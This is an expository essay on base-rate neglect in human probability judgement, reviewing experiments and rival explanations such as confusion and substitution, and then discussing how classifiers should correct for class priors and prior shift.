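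As in the experiments with staged evidence, some of this apparent neglect may come from people reporting their priors imprecisely. A doctor might also allow for a laboratory mixing up two patients' results when judging a result, but not when stating the test's accuracy. However, Rottman's main analysis left out the roughly 5% of judgements that moved in the wrong direction. Including them lowered the prior weight after a negative test from 0.88 to 0.81 and made almost no difference after a positive one.

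The weights do not show that the doctors combined a prior with a likelihood ratio in their heads. Rottman thinks it more plausible that they recalled similar patients with the same test result and estimated how many turned out to have cancer. As with natural sampling, those memories would already reflect how common the disease was.

### When personal beliefs do not help

The social judgements in the table come from *Background beliefs in Bayesian inference* (Evans, Handley and colleagues, 2002). In its five experiments, either the prior or the evidence could come from participants' own beliefs or from statistics the researchers provided. Beliefs and statistics both influenced participants' answers, but beliefs tended to have more influence.

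This suggests that people should use a prior more when it is their own, but the prior weight was only 0.03 in the experiment where both the prior and the evidence came from participants' own beliefs. Participants seem to have relied on their beliefs about how strong the evidence was instead of their beliefs about the base rate.

Rottman's doctors may have done better because they were experts, or because they estimated the prior before judging the test results. Evans and colleagues found that asking for the prior first could make people use it more, though not as much as Rottman's doctors did. The order of questions can't be the whole explanation, because Howe's participants also drew their priors first and many still ignored them. None of these experiments compared experts and beginners on the same task, so we don't know how much of the doctors' advantage came from expertise.

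### Lifespans and film takings

Most people have years of experience with how long things last and how large they get, even if they have never seen the statistics. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) tested whether people use this experience when they make predictions. In the study, 350 students predicted, for example, how long a man would live, given that he was already 39, or how much a film would earn in total, given that it had taken $10 million so far. Each student answered one question on each of five topics. The researchers compared the median answers with predictions based on real data, including the takings of 5,302 films.

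To see how the prior affects the prediction, suppose we meet a man who is 60 and hear of a film that has grossed $60 million so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that we are equally likely to come across something at any point in its course. The likelihood of meeting the man at 60 is 1/60 if he lives to 60, 1/90 if he lives to 90, and zero if he dies before 60. The likelihoods for the film are the same, with millions of dollars in place of years.

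The priors are very different. Ignoring infant deaths, lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 16. If we multiply this curve by the likelihoods and take the median of the result, the prediction for the man is about 76 years. Most films earn little, but a few earn enormous amounts. The probability of a given total is roughly proportional to

1 / total^g

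where g is about 1.7. Multiplying by the likelihood, 1/total, gives 1/total^(g+1). If the film has taken t so far, the probability that its total will exceed some larger amount x is then

(t/x)^g

The median is the value of x that makes this probability one half, so

x = 2^(1/g) × t, or about 1.5 × t

The film should therefore make about $90 million. Using the lifespan prior for the film, or the film prior for the man, would give the wrong answer. The rule for films would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15.

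Someone who used only the likelihoods would have no reason to treat the man and the film differently. In both cases, the total with the highest likelihood is 60, and choosing it would mean predicting that the man will die immediately and the film will earn nothing more. With a standard "uninformative" prior, intended for someone with no relevant experience, the prediction is double the observed number in both cases, or 120 years for the man and $120 million for the film.

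The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. They were also close for cake baking times, which do not follow any simple curve.

The students were less accurate about the reigns of pharaohs. The best prediction of a reign's total length is the time already served plus a constant, about 6.5 years in the historical data. The students' predictions were too high, so the researchers asked 35 others how long a pharaoh typically reigned. Their median answer was 30 years. A prior based on that belief raises the constant to about 12 years, and the resulting predictions closely match the students'. The students seem to have reasoned sensibly from a mistaken prior, but an analyst with only the historical figures could have taken this for an error in reasoning.

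These results are strong evidence that people use prior knowledge in such predictions, but some of the questions hardly test whether they combine it with evidence. Predicting that an 18-year-old will live to about 75 requires knowing only the average lifespan. Predictions for men of 83 or 96 are more informative, because a sensible answer must account for both the man's age and how long people usually live. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also did not estimate a prior weight, so their results do not directly contradict the weights estimated in other tasks.

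### Can a crowd look Bayesian when its members are not?

Each student made only one prediction per topic, so it was the group's predictions that closely matched Bayes' rule. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the individuals might know very little. They proposed that each person remembers just a couple of cases and answers with the smallest one that is still possible. Someone who remembers men who died at 70 and 89 would predict 70 for a man of 50, and 89 for a man of 75. For a man older than both, they would add a fixed percentage to his age.

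Different people remember different cases, so a large group's memories together reflect the whole distribution of lifespans. A model in which each person remembers only two cases reproduced the students' median answers even better than the Bayesian model did, so the students may have been Bayesian only on average.

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) replied with an experiment that followed individuals. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana for 20 predictions about each topic. They linked the questions, so that if someone predicted that a man would live to 80, a later question would give a random age between 0 and 80. They also mixed questions on different topics together.

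Someone who remembered only two cases would soon give the same answer every round. Once the person who remembers 70 and 89 has answered 70, the next age cannot be above 70, so the answer is 70 again. In simulations of the two-case model, at least 94% of people gave a constant answer after ten rounds for every topic except film takings, where 77% did. A Bayesian's answers would keep varying with the question. If the Bayesian also chose each answer at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the distribution of answers would eventually match the prior, whatever number the first question contained.

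Most people kept adjusting their predictions to the number in the question. Over the last ten questions about film takings, predictions rose by an average of 86 cents for every extra dollar in the question, and only one person in 35 showed no rise. For poems and pharaohs, three people showed none. Lifespans and running times are a weaker test, because a Bayesian's predictions would also be nearly constant unless the number in the question was high. For running times, 16 people showed no rise.

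The distributions of answers were generally close to what the Bayesian model predicted. The two-case model did much worse for films and pharaohs but slightly better for poems and lifespans.

This refutes the idea that each person relies on the same two cases every time, but it does not show that people carry out Bayesian calculations. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that someone with many memories could recall a few different cases for each question and give much the same answers. People could also produce a rising pattern without Bayes' rule, by adding half to every film's takings. But they would still have to know that adding half suits films and not lifespans, which is knowledge about the prior.

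### Learning a prior through movement

People can also use a prior that they would find hard to put into words. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor showed the hand's position but was shifted to one side, by a different amount on each trial. The shift averaged 1 centimetre, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. Halfway through the movement, people glimpsed the cursor, sometimes clearly and sometimes as a blur, and on some trials they did not see it at all.

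After a clear glimpse, a person should correct for the shift they saw. Without a glimpse, they should correct for the average shift of 1 centimetre. After a blurred one, the best correction is in between:

best estimate = w × shift seen + (1 − w) × average shift

w = variance of the shifts / (variance of the shifts + variance of the visual error)

If the blur causes errors with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, w is one half. Someone who seems to see a shift of 2 centimetres should then correct for 1.5 centimetres. People who relied only on what they saw would correct for 2 centimetres no matter how blurred the cursor was.

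After about a thousand practice trials, people's corrections moved closer to the average shift as the cursor became more blurred, much as the formula requires. They saw where they had ended up only on trials with a clear glimpse, so they could not have learned the right correction for each level of blur by trial and error. They had learned how often different shifts occurred and relied on that knowledge more when what they saw was less reliable. Like the people who learned to classify bars of different heights, they learned the prior through long practice and used it in their responses without having to state or calculate a probability.

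## Do people use only likelihoods?

People ignored the base rate almost completely in some experiments and used it almost perfectly in others. The table compares the main experiments by how people learned the base rate, what evidence they had about the case, and how much weight they gave the base rate. A weight of 1 is correct, and 0 is complete neglect.

| Experiment | Source of the base rate | Evidence about the case | Weight given to the base rate |
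|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, engineers and lawyers | Stated number | Personality description | About 0.1 on average |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, engineers and lawyers | Stated number, plus a draw from an urn | Personality description | Just under 0.5 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, football | A team's record for the season | Half-time score | About 1 |
| Bar-Hillel, cab problem | Stated share of cabs | Stated accuracy of a witness | 36% gave an answer that ignored it |
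| Bar-Hillel, suicide problem | Stated share of adults | Stated ratio of two rates | 43% gave an answer that ignored it |
| Bordalo and colleagues, urns | Stated chance of each urn | Colour of a ball | Often all or nothing |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, percentages | Stated percentage | Stated hit and false-alarm rates | 16% of answers were Bayesian |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, counts | Contained in the counts | Counts of cases | 46% of answers were Bayesian |
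| Esponda and colleagues | Stated number, then 200 outcomes | Stated accuracy of a test | About 0.5 at first, 0.7 after feedback |
| Benjamin, pooled urn experiments | Stated chance of each urn | Several balls at once | 0.60 |
| Stengård and colleagues | Stated percentage | Stated hit and false-alarm rates | Almost 0 in one group, almost 1 in the other |
| Rusconi and colleagues | Tickets in an urn | Letters on a card | Some, but added instead of multiplied |
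| Ashinoff and colleagues | Own previous answer | One bead at a time | Above 0.75 for 93% of people |
| Howe and colleagues | Own chart of beliefs | Five chips | Below 0.1 for 51%, above 0.9 for 18% |
| Rottman | Doctor's own estimate | Result of a medical test | 0.66 after a positive test, 0.88 after a negative one |
| Evans and colleagues | Own belief | Own belief about its strength | 0.03 |
| Griffiths and Tenenbaum | Everyday experience | One number, such as a man's age | Close to Bayes' rule |
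| Körding and Wolpert | About 1,000 practice movements | Glimpse of a cursor | Close to Bayes' rule |

These entries are not strictly comparable. Howe and colleagues defined their weight differently, and for some experiments we know only how many people ignored the base rate or answered correctly. Still, the differences are too large to come from differences in measurement alone. People tend to use a base rate most when they have learned it through long experience, and least when they read it as a number beside evidence about a particular case. But participants in the experiment by Evans and colleagues gave almost no weight to base rates they themselves believed, and half of Howe's participants ignored a prior they had just drawn.

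The claim that people use only likelihoods can mean at least four things, each with its own predictions:

- Universal neglect: everyone gives the prior no weight. Changing the base rate should then never change anyone's answer.
- Occasional neglect: some people give the prior no weight in some tasks. In those tasks, some answers should match the likelihood-only figure while others take account of the base rate.
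- Confusion: people mistake P(E|H) for P(H|E). They should then repeat the hit rate, however common the evidence is under the rival hypothesis.
- Substitution: people judge how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis and report that as its probability. Their answers should then depend on both likelihoods, and they should do better when someone asks them about support directly.

### The argument for universal neglect

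Few researchers have defended universal neglect, though some have come close. Bar-Hillel (1983), in *The base rate fallacy controversy*, wrote that base rates in Bayesian problems are "largely ignored in favor of the diagnostic information at hand". Thompson and Schumann (1987), in a paper on statistical evidence in criminal trials, said that people often "ignore or underutilize" base rates. That phrase covers a wide range, since ignoring a base rate means giving it a weight of 0 and underutilizing it could mean a weight of 0.9.

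An argument for the strong claim would go like this:

1. In the classic problems, many people's answers stay the same when the base rate changes.
2. An answer that does not depend on the base rate must come from the likelihoods.
3. What many people do in these problems, everyone does.
4. What people do in these problems, they do whenever they judge a probability.

The opening premise is true. In the cab problem, the most common answer matched the witness's accuracy regardless of each company's share of the cabs, and the median estimate of the probability that Dick was an engineer was 50% in both groups.

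But someone can ignore the base rate without using the likelihoods. An answer of 80% to the cab problem may come from comparing two likelihoods or from repeating the witness's accuracy, and Bordalo and colleagues identify a third source. Some people seem to ask how often a ball matches the main colour of its urn, whichever urn it came from. If the computer picks urn A 25% of the time and 80% of the balls in each urn match, the answer is

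0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 80%

This is the correct answer to a question about how reliable balls are in general, and it would be 80% for any base rate. When the researchers described the balls as matching their urns, the share of people who reported thinking only about the match rose from 7% to 18%, while the share who reported thinking only about the ball's colour fell from 12% to 7%.

Judging by resemblance also differs from using likelihoods alone. The forum post *The Heuristic About Representativeness Heuristic* gives the example of ufologists. A world with many ufologists resembles a world with UFOs, but human psychology would probably produce ufologists even if there were no UFOs, so their existence is very weak evidence. Someone who judges by resemblance can therefore misjudge the evidence as well as neglect the prior, and telling them the base rate would correct only the second error.

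Many people ignore the base rate, but not everyone does, even in the classic studies. In each of Bar-Hillel's two problems, fewer than half of the participants gave the answer that ignores the base rate. In one of Bordalo and colleagues' urn problems, a third of people made the opposite mistake and answered with the base rate alone.

Generalising from these problems to all judgements also fails, because there are clear counterexamples. None of the Constance students ignored a football team's record, and people who reached for a target without seeing their hand relied more on the average shift when the cursor was blurred.

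### Koehler's review and the replies

None of this is evidence against occasional neglect, so researchers have mostly argued about how common neglect is and whether it matters. Koehler concluded in 1996 that base rates are "almost always used", but that how much people use them depends on how a task is structured and presented. In Koehler's account, people use base rates more when they learn them implicitly or can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual case.

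The claim that people use base rates is much weaker than it may sound. In the original engineers and lawyers experiment, the base rate had a statistically significant effect on judgements, but a far smaller one than Bayes' rule requires. Researchers will therefore report that people use base rates if they test these data against a weight of 0 (no use at all), but that people neglect them if they test against a weight of 1 (the full weight under Bayes' rule). A commentator on Koehler's review, who thought it right in substance but wrong in tone, made the general point that the meaning of an experimental result depends on the null hypothesis.

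Koehler also questioned whether researchers should count every departure from Bayes' rule as an error. They often don't check whether the rule's assumptions hold in their problems, or find out what participants were trying to achieve. Outside the laboratory, base rates can be ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. Koehler argued that people can ignore a base rate "with impunity" when other information makes it redundant.

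The journal published replies alongside the review. Thomsen and Borgida (1996), in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, found it persuasive but thought Koehler might have overstated the case. They agreed that researchers should broaden their methods but wanted to keep laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. That seems right, since Koehler's own claim that people use base rates more in some tasks than in others rests largely on such experiments.

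Connolly (1996), in *Are base rates a natural category of information?*, went further than Koehler, arguing that the fallacy exists only in experiments where each piece of information is clearly either a base rate or evidence about the case, and where people make their judgement in two stages. Real situations may not divide up this way, and the fallacy would then be undefined. For example, a football team's record shows both how often the team wins and how good it is. Medical screening divides up more neatly, so the objection does not apply everywhere.

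Levi objected that Koehler had overlooked indeterminate probabilities, since a person may have no single definite prior. In the cab problem, for example, someone unsure which group of cabs to consider might accept any prior for Blue between 15% and 30%. The witness's report would then justify any answer between 41% and 63%, so 41% would not be the only justified answer, but 80% would still be too high.

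In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer welcomed the review and gave a personal example of why presentation matters. While driving to an HIV test, he pictured 10,000 German men. Two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 would test positive without having it, so a positive result would mean only a 4% chance of infection.

Such counts already contain the base rate, so people's success with them only weakly supports Koehler's claim that people use base rates. Gigerenzer also accused researchers of a double standard because they use significance tests, which don't incorporate base rates, to decide whether participants reason by Bayes' rule.

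### Mistaking a likelihood for a probability

By 1983, Bar-Hillel had listed the inversion of conditional probabilities as one explanation for base-rate neglect. Answers to the mammogram problem support this explanation, because far more people give the hit rate of 80% than the likelihood-only answer of 89%. But people who answer 80% could be trying to compare the likelihoods and doing it badly.

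Problems in which the hypotheses start out equally probable provide a better test, because ignoring the base rate then makes no difference to the answer. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a feature occurs in 30% of the first and 20% of the second. Someone with the feature has a 60% chance of belonging to the first group, and people who use only likelihoods will also answer 60%, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. But people who confuse the probability of the feature given the group with the probability of the group given the feature will answer 30% for the first group and 20% for the second. These answers add up to 50%, but they should add up to 100% because the person must belong to one of the two groups.

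In 1999, 45 people at the University of Hertfordshire solved problems in which they judged the probability of both hypotheses. Their answers departed from Bayes' rule in the same way as the inverse probabilities. When the inverse probabilities did not add up to 100%, the participants' totals tended to be off in the same direction. Base-rate neglect cannot explain these totals, because likelihood-only judgements always add up to 100%.

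But confusion does not explain every classic result. In the suicide problem, the likelihood-only answer was the most common, even in versions that gave a rate people could have repeated.

A contributor to an online forum about rationality has tentatively suggested that the same confusion of likelihood with probability lies behind several biases. The idea draws on a textbook by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose method for calculating with Bayesian networks keeps probabilities and likelihoods separate until the end. The contributor speculates that the mind also tracks something like likelihood, but that most people have no word for it, so they report it as a probability when they reason explicitly. For example, someone may conclude that a person is lying because the person denies it, as a liar would, even though an honest person would very probably deny it too.

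The contributor offers the same explanation for the conjunction fallacy. In the standard example, people read a description of a woman, Linda, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the description may well be more probable if Linda is a feminist bank teller than if she is any bank teller. Confusing the probability of the description given the job with the probability of the job given the description would explain both this error and base-rate neglect. Other theories also explain the conjunction fallacy, including the one in which people miscount remembered instances.

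A reader of the post objected that people do not conclude that someone is stealing a car whenever they hear a car alarm. Suppose that on a given night thieves target 1 car in 100,000, and that alarms sound in 90% of thefts and, by accident, in 1 of every 1,000 other cars. The likelihood ratio is 900, so someone who used only likelihoods would put the probability of a theft at 99.9%, but the true probability is about 0.9%. Most people seem to know that a theft is unlikely.

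The example shows that people don't always confuse the two, but they may still do so in word problems. Most people have heard many car alarms and encountered very few thefts, so they can remember how seldom an alarm means a theft. As with natural sampling, they don't have to combine a likelihood with a prior. The contributor also predicts that people would make fewer mistakes if they used separate words for probability and likelihood. An experiment could test this by teaching one group the distinction and giving another group the same amount of practice without it.

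### Judging how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis

People might instead understand probability well enough but answer a different question. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*, illustrate this with a set of 48 figures:

| | Circles | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 12 | 4 |
| White | 12 | 20 |

Someone draws a figure at random and says that it is a circle. Half the circles are black, so the probability that the figure is black is 50%. Before the announcement it was only 33%, because 16 of the 48 figures are black. The news that it is a circle therefore supports black, although black is no more probable than white. Psychologists call this support the impact of the evidence. Of the several ways to measure it, the researchers use

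impact = [P(E|H) − P(E|not H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|not H)]

which runs from −1 to 1. Here 75% of the black figures and 37.5% of the white ones are circles, so the impact on black is 0.375/1.125, or 1/3.

This measure is a likelihood-only judgement on a different scale:

likelihood-only judgement = P(E|H) / [P(E|H) + P(E|not H)] = (1 + impact) / 2

In the example, that is 67%. Someone who judges impact correctly and reports it on a scale from 0% to 100% will therefore give the same answer as someone who tries to apply Bayes' rule but forgets the prior. Researchers cannot tell the two apart by asking only for probabilities, so they also have to ask about impact.

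Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, asked people to judge both probability and impact for the same materials. These used real characteristics, such as a person's sex and whether the person likes figure skating. People judged impact more accurately than probability, and more consistently when they answered again a week later. Their judgements of impact also predicted whether they would overestimate or underestimate a probability. We would expect these results if people substitute impact for probability. It is harder to see why people who confuse P(E|H) with P(H|E) would be good at judging impact, which requires comparing two likelihoods.

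With real characteristics, though, people may have good reason to let impact influence their answers, because a hypothesis with strong evidence for it is usually probable. Mangiarulo and colleagues removed this reason by using arbitrary shapes and patterns. In three experiments, 104 students at the University of Trento saw a set of figures for three or four seconds, learned one feature of a figure drawn from the set, and guessed the other, earning €0.15 for each correct guess. The researchers paired the sets so that the same answer was equally probable in both, but the evidence supported it in one and counted against it in the other.

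Between 57% and 63% of the time, the students chose the answer that the evidence supported, although on average it was no more probable than the alternative. They chose the wrong answer on 27% to 33% of trials when the evidence supported the more probable answer, and on 48% to 53% when it supported the less probable one.

Impact clearly affected these guesses but did not determine them. Someone who used impact alone would have been wrong on every trial where the evidence supported the less probable answer. The students were wrong on only about half of those trials, so they must have given some weight to how common each feature was, or guessed on some trials.

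In the first experiment, the effect also depended on which feature students learned. Those who learned a figure's colour chose the supported shape 70% of the time, but those who learned its shape chose the supported colour only 45% of the time. Mangiarulo and colleagues suggest that shape was less noticeable, so students who learned it relied mostly on how common each colour was and didn't update. If so, they neglected the evidence instead of the base rate, though 45% is also close to what guessing would produce. In the third experiment, which used the curvature and direction of lines, the choice of feature made no reliable difference.

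The researchers acknowledge that their results are compatible with base-rate neglect, as the algebra above implies. Anyone who chooses the less probable answer because the evidence supports it has also given the base rate too little weight. The evidence that people judge impact better than probability favours substitution, but we cannot tell from the final answers whether a person started with the wrong question or forgot the prior while working on the right one.

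Substitution does not fit all the word problems either. It correctly predicts 75% in the suicide problem, but in the mammogram problem it predicts 89%, which hardly anyone answers. The 7% of answers in which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate may be a partial exception, since that difference is the numerator of the impact formula. Other measures of impact do depend on the prior. For example, a positive mammogram raises the probability of cancer by only 6.8 percentage points, from 1% to 7.8%, but would raise it far more if cancer were common. People who report impact may therefore not be using likelihoods alone.

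### Why one answer is not enough

A single answer cannot even show whether someone misjudged the prior or the evidence. Someone could arrive at 80% in the cab problem in any of these ways:

| Weight on the fleet shares | How accurate they think the witness is | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | about 90% | 80% |
| 1 | about 96% | 80% |

The person in the last row has used the base rate correctly but trusted the witness too much. To rule this out, a researcher could ask how accurate the person thinks the witness is, or change the fleet shares and see how much the answer changes. If the fleet shares changed, the answer from the person in the first row would stay the same.

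The same ambiguity affects conservatism. Suppose urn A has a prior probability of 20% and the evidence is four times as probable under A as under the other urn. The correct answer is 50%, but someone answers 40%. They may have given the evidence a weight of 0.71 or the prior a weight of 1.29. A. Y. Shavit writes in *Two base rates, two weights* that no existing data distinguish these explanations. That seems too strong. People in Edwards's experiments updated too little even when both urns were equally probable at the start, so their error must have come from how they used the evidence or reported their answer.

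Shavit puts the two base rates that a person can neglect, that of the condition and that of the cue (here, a positive test), into one formula. Leaving out an overall scale factor, it is

log judgement = log hit rate + p × log base rate of condition − c × log base rate of positive tests

Here p and c are the weights a person gives to the two base rates, and Bayes' rule sets both to 1. With 1% of women having cancer and 10.3% testing positive, the extreme settings give these results for the mammogram problem:

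| | Ignores how common positive tests are (c = 0) | Uses it fully (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores how common cancer is (p = 0) | 80%, the hit rate | 7.8 times as probable as before |
| Uses it fully (p = 1) | 0.8%, the share with cancer and a positive test | 7.8%, the correct answer |

The top right entry measures how much a positive test multiplies the probability of cancer, which is another kind of impact and not itself a probability. The scheme thus places confusion and substitution side by side, as errors that differ in whether the person accounts for how common positive tests are.

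Research on how people learn to predict outcomes provides some support for a separate weight on the cue. People often judge a frequent cue to be a better predictor than an equally good rare one, a bias called the cue-density effect. In an experiment published by Vadillo and colleagues in 2011, an outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time, yet people gave higher predictions for the frequent cue. They did not show this bias when judging how strongly the cue caused the outcome. As Shavit acknowledges, noise or a skewed sample could also produce such effects, so they do not prove that people underweight a second base rate.

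Many experiments could not have detected the second weight. If people choose between cancer and no cancer after a positive test, the probabilities of both have the same denominator, 10.3%, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Someone who ignores that figure will make the same choices as someone who uses it perfectly. To detect the difference, researchers have to ask people to rate how probable the outcome is, or to compare two cues that differ in frequency.

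Leaving out the second base rate, the share of women who test positive, can also make people seem to neglect the first. If the base rate of cancer rises from 1% to 10%, the share who test positive rises from 10.3% to 16.6%, so the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer rises about sixfold, from 7.8% to 48%. An analyst who expected it to rise tenfold would assign a perfect Bayesian a prior weight of about 0.8 instead of 1. The odds formula behind most published estimates of the prior weight avoids this error because the rate of positive tests cancels out.

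The central prediction is that p and c are separate weights, so a single weight cannot describe how people use both base rates. Nobody has tested this yet. Shavit has designed an experiment to do so, but the two base rates are hard to vary independently because making a condition more common usually makes positive tests more common too. Across the nine main combinations in the design, the base rates correlate at about 0.93. Four further combinations with weaker cues reduce this correlation enough to estimate both weights. In simulations that used yes-or-no answers instead of ratings, 30 participants were usually enough to distinguish a prior weight of 0.7 from 1, but distinguishing 0.9 from 1 required about 185.

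## How classifiers should handle base rates

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a class, such as spam or genuine email, or gives each class a probability. Classifiers shouldn't neglect base rates just because people often do. The experiments describe how people judge, and a program that copied their most common answer to the cab problem would also be wrong. Most explanations of this neglect also involve difficulties that programs don't have. People may overlook a base rate, think it irrelevant or struggle to multiply by it, but a program can multiply by any number it receives.

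A developer who leaves out the base rate still makes an assumption about it, because a probability calculated from likelihoods alone is correct only if the classes are equally common. This is true even when the developer leaves it out for one of the better reasons, such as the figure being unknown, out of date or taken from the wrong population.

### Where the base rate enters

A generative classifier models what the cases in each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to infer a case's class. Tasche (2017) writes out this calculation in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, with the prior as a separate term. Naive Bayes, the model applied earlier to patients' symptoms, is a generative classifier. Its prior is a single number that a developer can read and replace. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of genuine emails, a likelihood ratio of 20. If half of all email is spam,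 an email with this word has a 95% chance of being spam. If the share of spam falls to 10%, the developer changes the prior and the probability becomes 69%.

The developer still has to find the right base rate. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that ranks possible diagnoses by a probability similar to that of naive Bayes, calculated from how often diagnoses and clinical terms occur together in huge collections of text. Any base rate in such counts reflects how often people write about a disease, which may differ greatly from how common it is among patients.

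A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or a typical neural network, learns to estimate the probability of each class directly from the features. It has no separate term for the prior, but it absorbs one from the training examples. In logistic regression, the log odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Bayes' rule adds the prior log odds to the log likelihood ratio, so the prior becomes part of the constant and can't be read from it separately.

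### Training on equal numbers of each class

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a study in which researchers select equal numbers of people with and without a disease. The outputs of a classifier trained on these people include a prior of 50%. Developers also balance data on purpose, and Tasche mentions the practice of randomly discarding examples of the common class to make training easier.

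Balanced training data has prior odds of 1, so a classifier that has learned perfectly from it outputs odds equal to the likelihood ratio. Its output is therefore based on likelihoods alone, like the judgements of the people who searched for equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

To correct the output, as with those people's samples, we replace the prior odds in training with the prior odds in use:

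correct odds = output odds × (prior odds in use ÷ prior odds in training)

Suppose half the people in a classifier's training data were sick, but only 1% of the people it will be used on are. If it outputs a 90% probability that someone is sick, the output odds are 9. Multiplying these by the prior odds in use (1/99) and dividing by the prior odds in training (1) gives correct odds of 1/11, or a probability of about 8%. The table shows the same correction for other outputs.

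| Output after balanced training | If 1% are positive | If 10% are positive | If 60% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% | 93% |
| 99% | 50% | 92% | 99.3% |

With more than two classes, the program multiplies each class's output by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, without retraining the classifier. With two classes, the correction doesn't change the order of cases, so a hospital that only wants to see the most suspicious scans first doesn't need it.

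Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial data set. They trained a neural network on 500 examples of each of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up from 10% to 90%. When the first class made up 10%, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, hardly better than a program that always chose the second class. Correcting for the true proportions raised this to 94.0%. When the first class made up 90%, the uncorrected network was right 88.5% of the time, which is worse than always choosing that class, and the correction raised its accuracy to 92.0%.

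### Estimating an unknown prior

Developers may not know how common each class is in the population where a classifier will be used. If they balanced the training data by discarding examples, they can go back to the original proportions, provided the data came from that population. Otherwise, the new cases contain some information about the proportions, even without labels.

Saerens and colleagues use the training prior as their first estimate, correct every output with it, and average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. They repeat these steps until the estimate settles, which took at most five rounds in their experiment. When the true share was 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%. Although this was much too high, using it still raised accuracy to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

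A simpler method needs only the share of cases that the classifier flags:

estimated prior = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses this formula because false alarms by its automatic judge would otherwise make such tendencies look too common. If 1% of cases are positive, a classifier with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% will flag 10.8% of them all. The formula then gives 0.008/0.8, which is the correct 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 10.5% and the formula still uses 10%, the estimate rises to 1.6%. Small errors in the measured rates can greatly distort the estimate when positives are rare, so *AuAu* accounts for such errors when calculating the uncertainty of its estimates.

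Tasche proves that both methods would find the true prior given unlimited data, as long as only the class proportions have changed. Another method, CDE-Iterate, can converge to the wrong prior even under those conditions.

### When the evidence changes too

Both the correction and these estimates assume prior shift, meaning that the classes become more or less common while cases within each class look the same as before. Tasche considers this assumption reasonable when the class causes the features. If a disease causes a rash, the rash should be about as common among people with the disease in a town with many cases as in a town with few. The assumption fits spam less well because senders change what they write as well as how much they send.

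If the assumption fails, a correct prior is not enough. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people test positive, and a new variant of the disease lowers the first rate to 45%. If 1% of people are sick, a positive result now means a 4% chance of disease, but the correction still gives 8%. The estimated prior will also be wrong. If the variant spreads until 10% of people are sick, 13.5% of people will test positive, and the formula above will give an estimate of 4.4% sick.

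One way to relax the assumption is to divide each class into subclasses. Severe cases may make up a larger share of sick people at a hospital than at a screening clinic, so sick people there look different as a group even if severe cases look the same in both places. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes estimating the new proportions of the subclasses from unlabelled cases. This method can't account for a variant that was absent from the training data.

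The original outputs also have to be accurate for the population that produced them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibration, an adjustment that makes their probabilities match observed frequencies. Correcting the prior doesn't remove overconfidence, because it leaves any error in the log odds unchanged, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows. If a classifier gives 90% where 80% would be right for balanced data, its odds are 2.25 times too high. At a prevalence of 1%, the corrected output is 8% instead of 4%, which is a smaller error in percentage points, but the odds are still 2.25 times too high.

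### The case for ignoring the prior

A developer may still prefer a rule that ignores how common the classes are. The prior may be impossible to estimate or may keep changing. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) handles a changing prior by continually updating the estimate, but this requires a steady supply of new cases and still assumes prior shift. The rare class may also be the one that matters, and a classifier with few errors overall can be useless if it misses that class.

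Compare a rule that is wrong about 10% of the cases in each class with a program that always says no:

| Share of positive cases | Errors by the rule | Errors by always saying no |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |

At 1% prevalence, always saying no makes a tenth as many errors as the rule, but it finds none of the positive cases, while the rule finds 90% of them. At 60% prevalence, the rule makes fewer errors and still finds 90% of the positive cases. Someone who had to choose without knowing the prevalence might reasonably pick the rule, since its error rate is 10% at any prevalence.

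This is the minimax argument, which recommends the rule whose worst possible error rate is smallest. If p is the share of positive cases, the overall error rate is

p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

When a classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate differ, its overall error rate is highest in a population made up entirely of the class it gets wrong more often. For a given classifier, lowering one rate usually raises the other, so the worst-case error rate is lowest when the two rates are equal.

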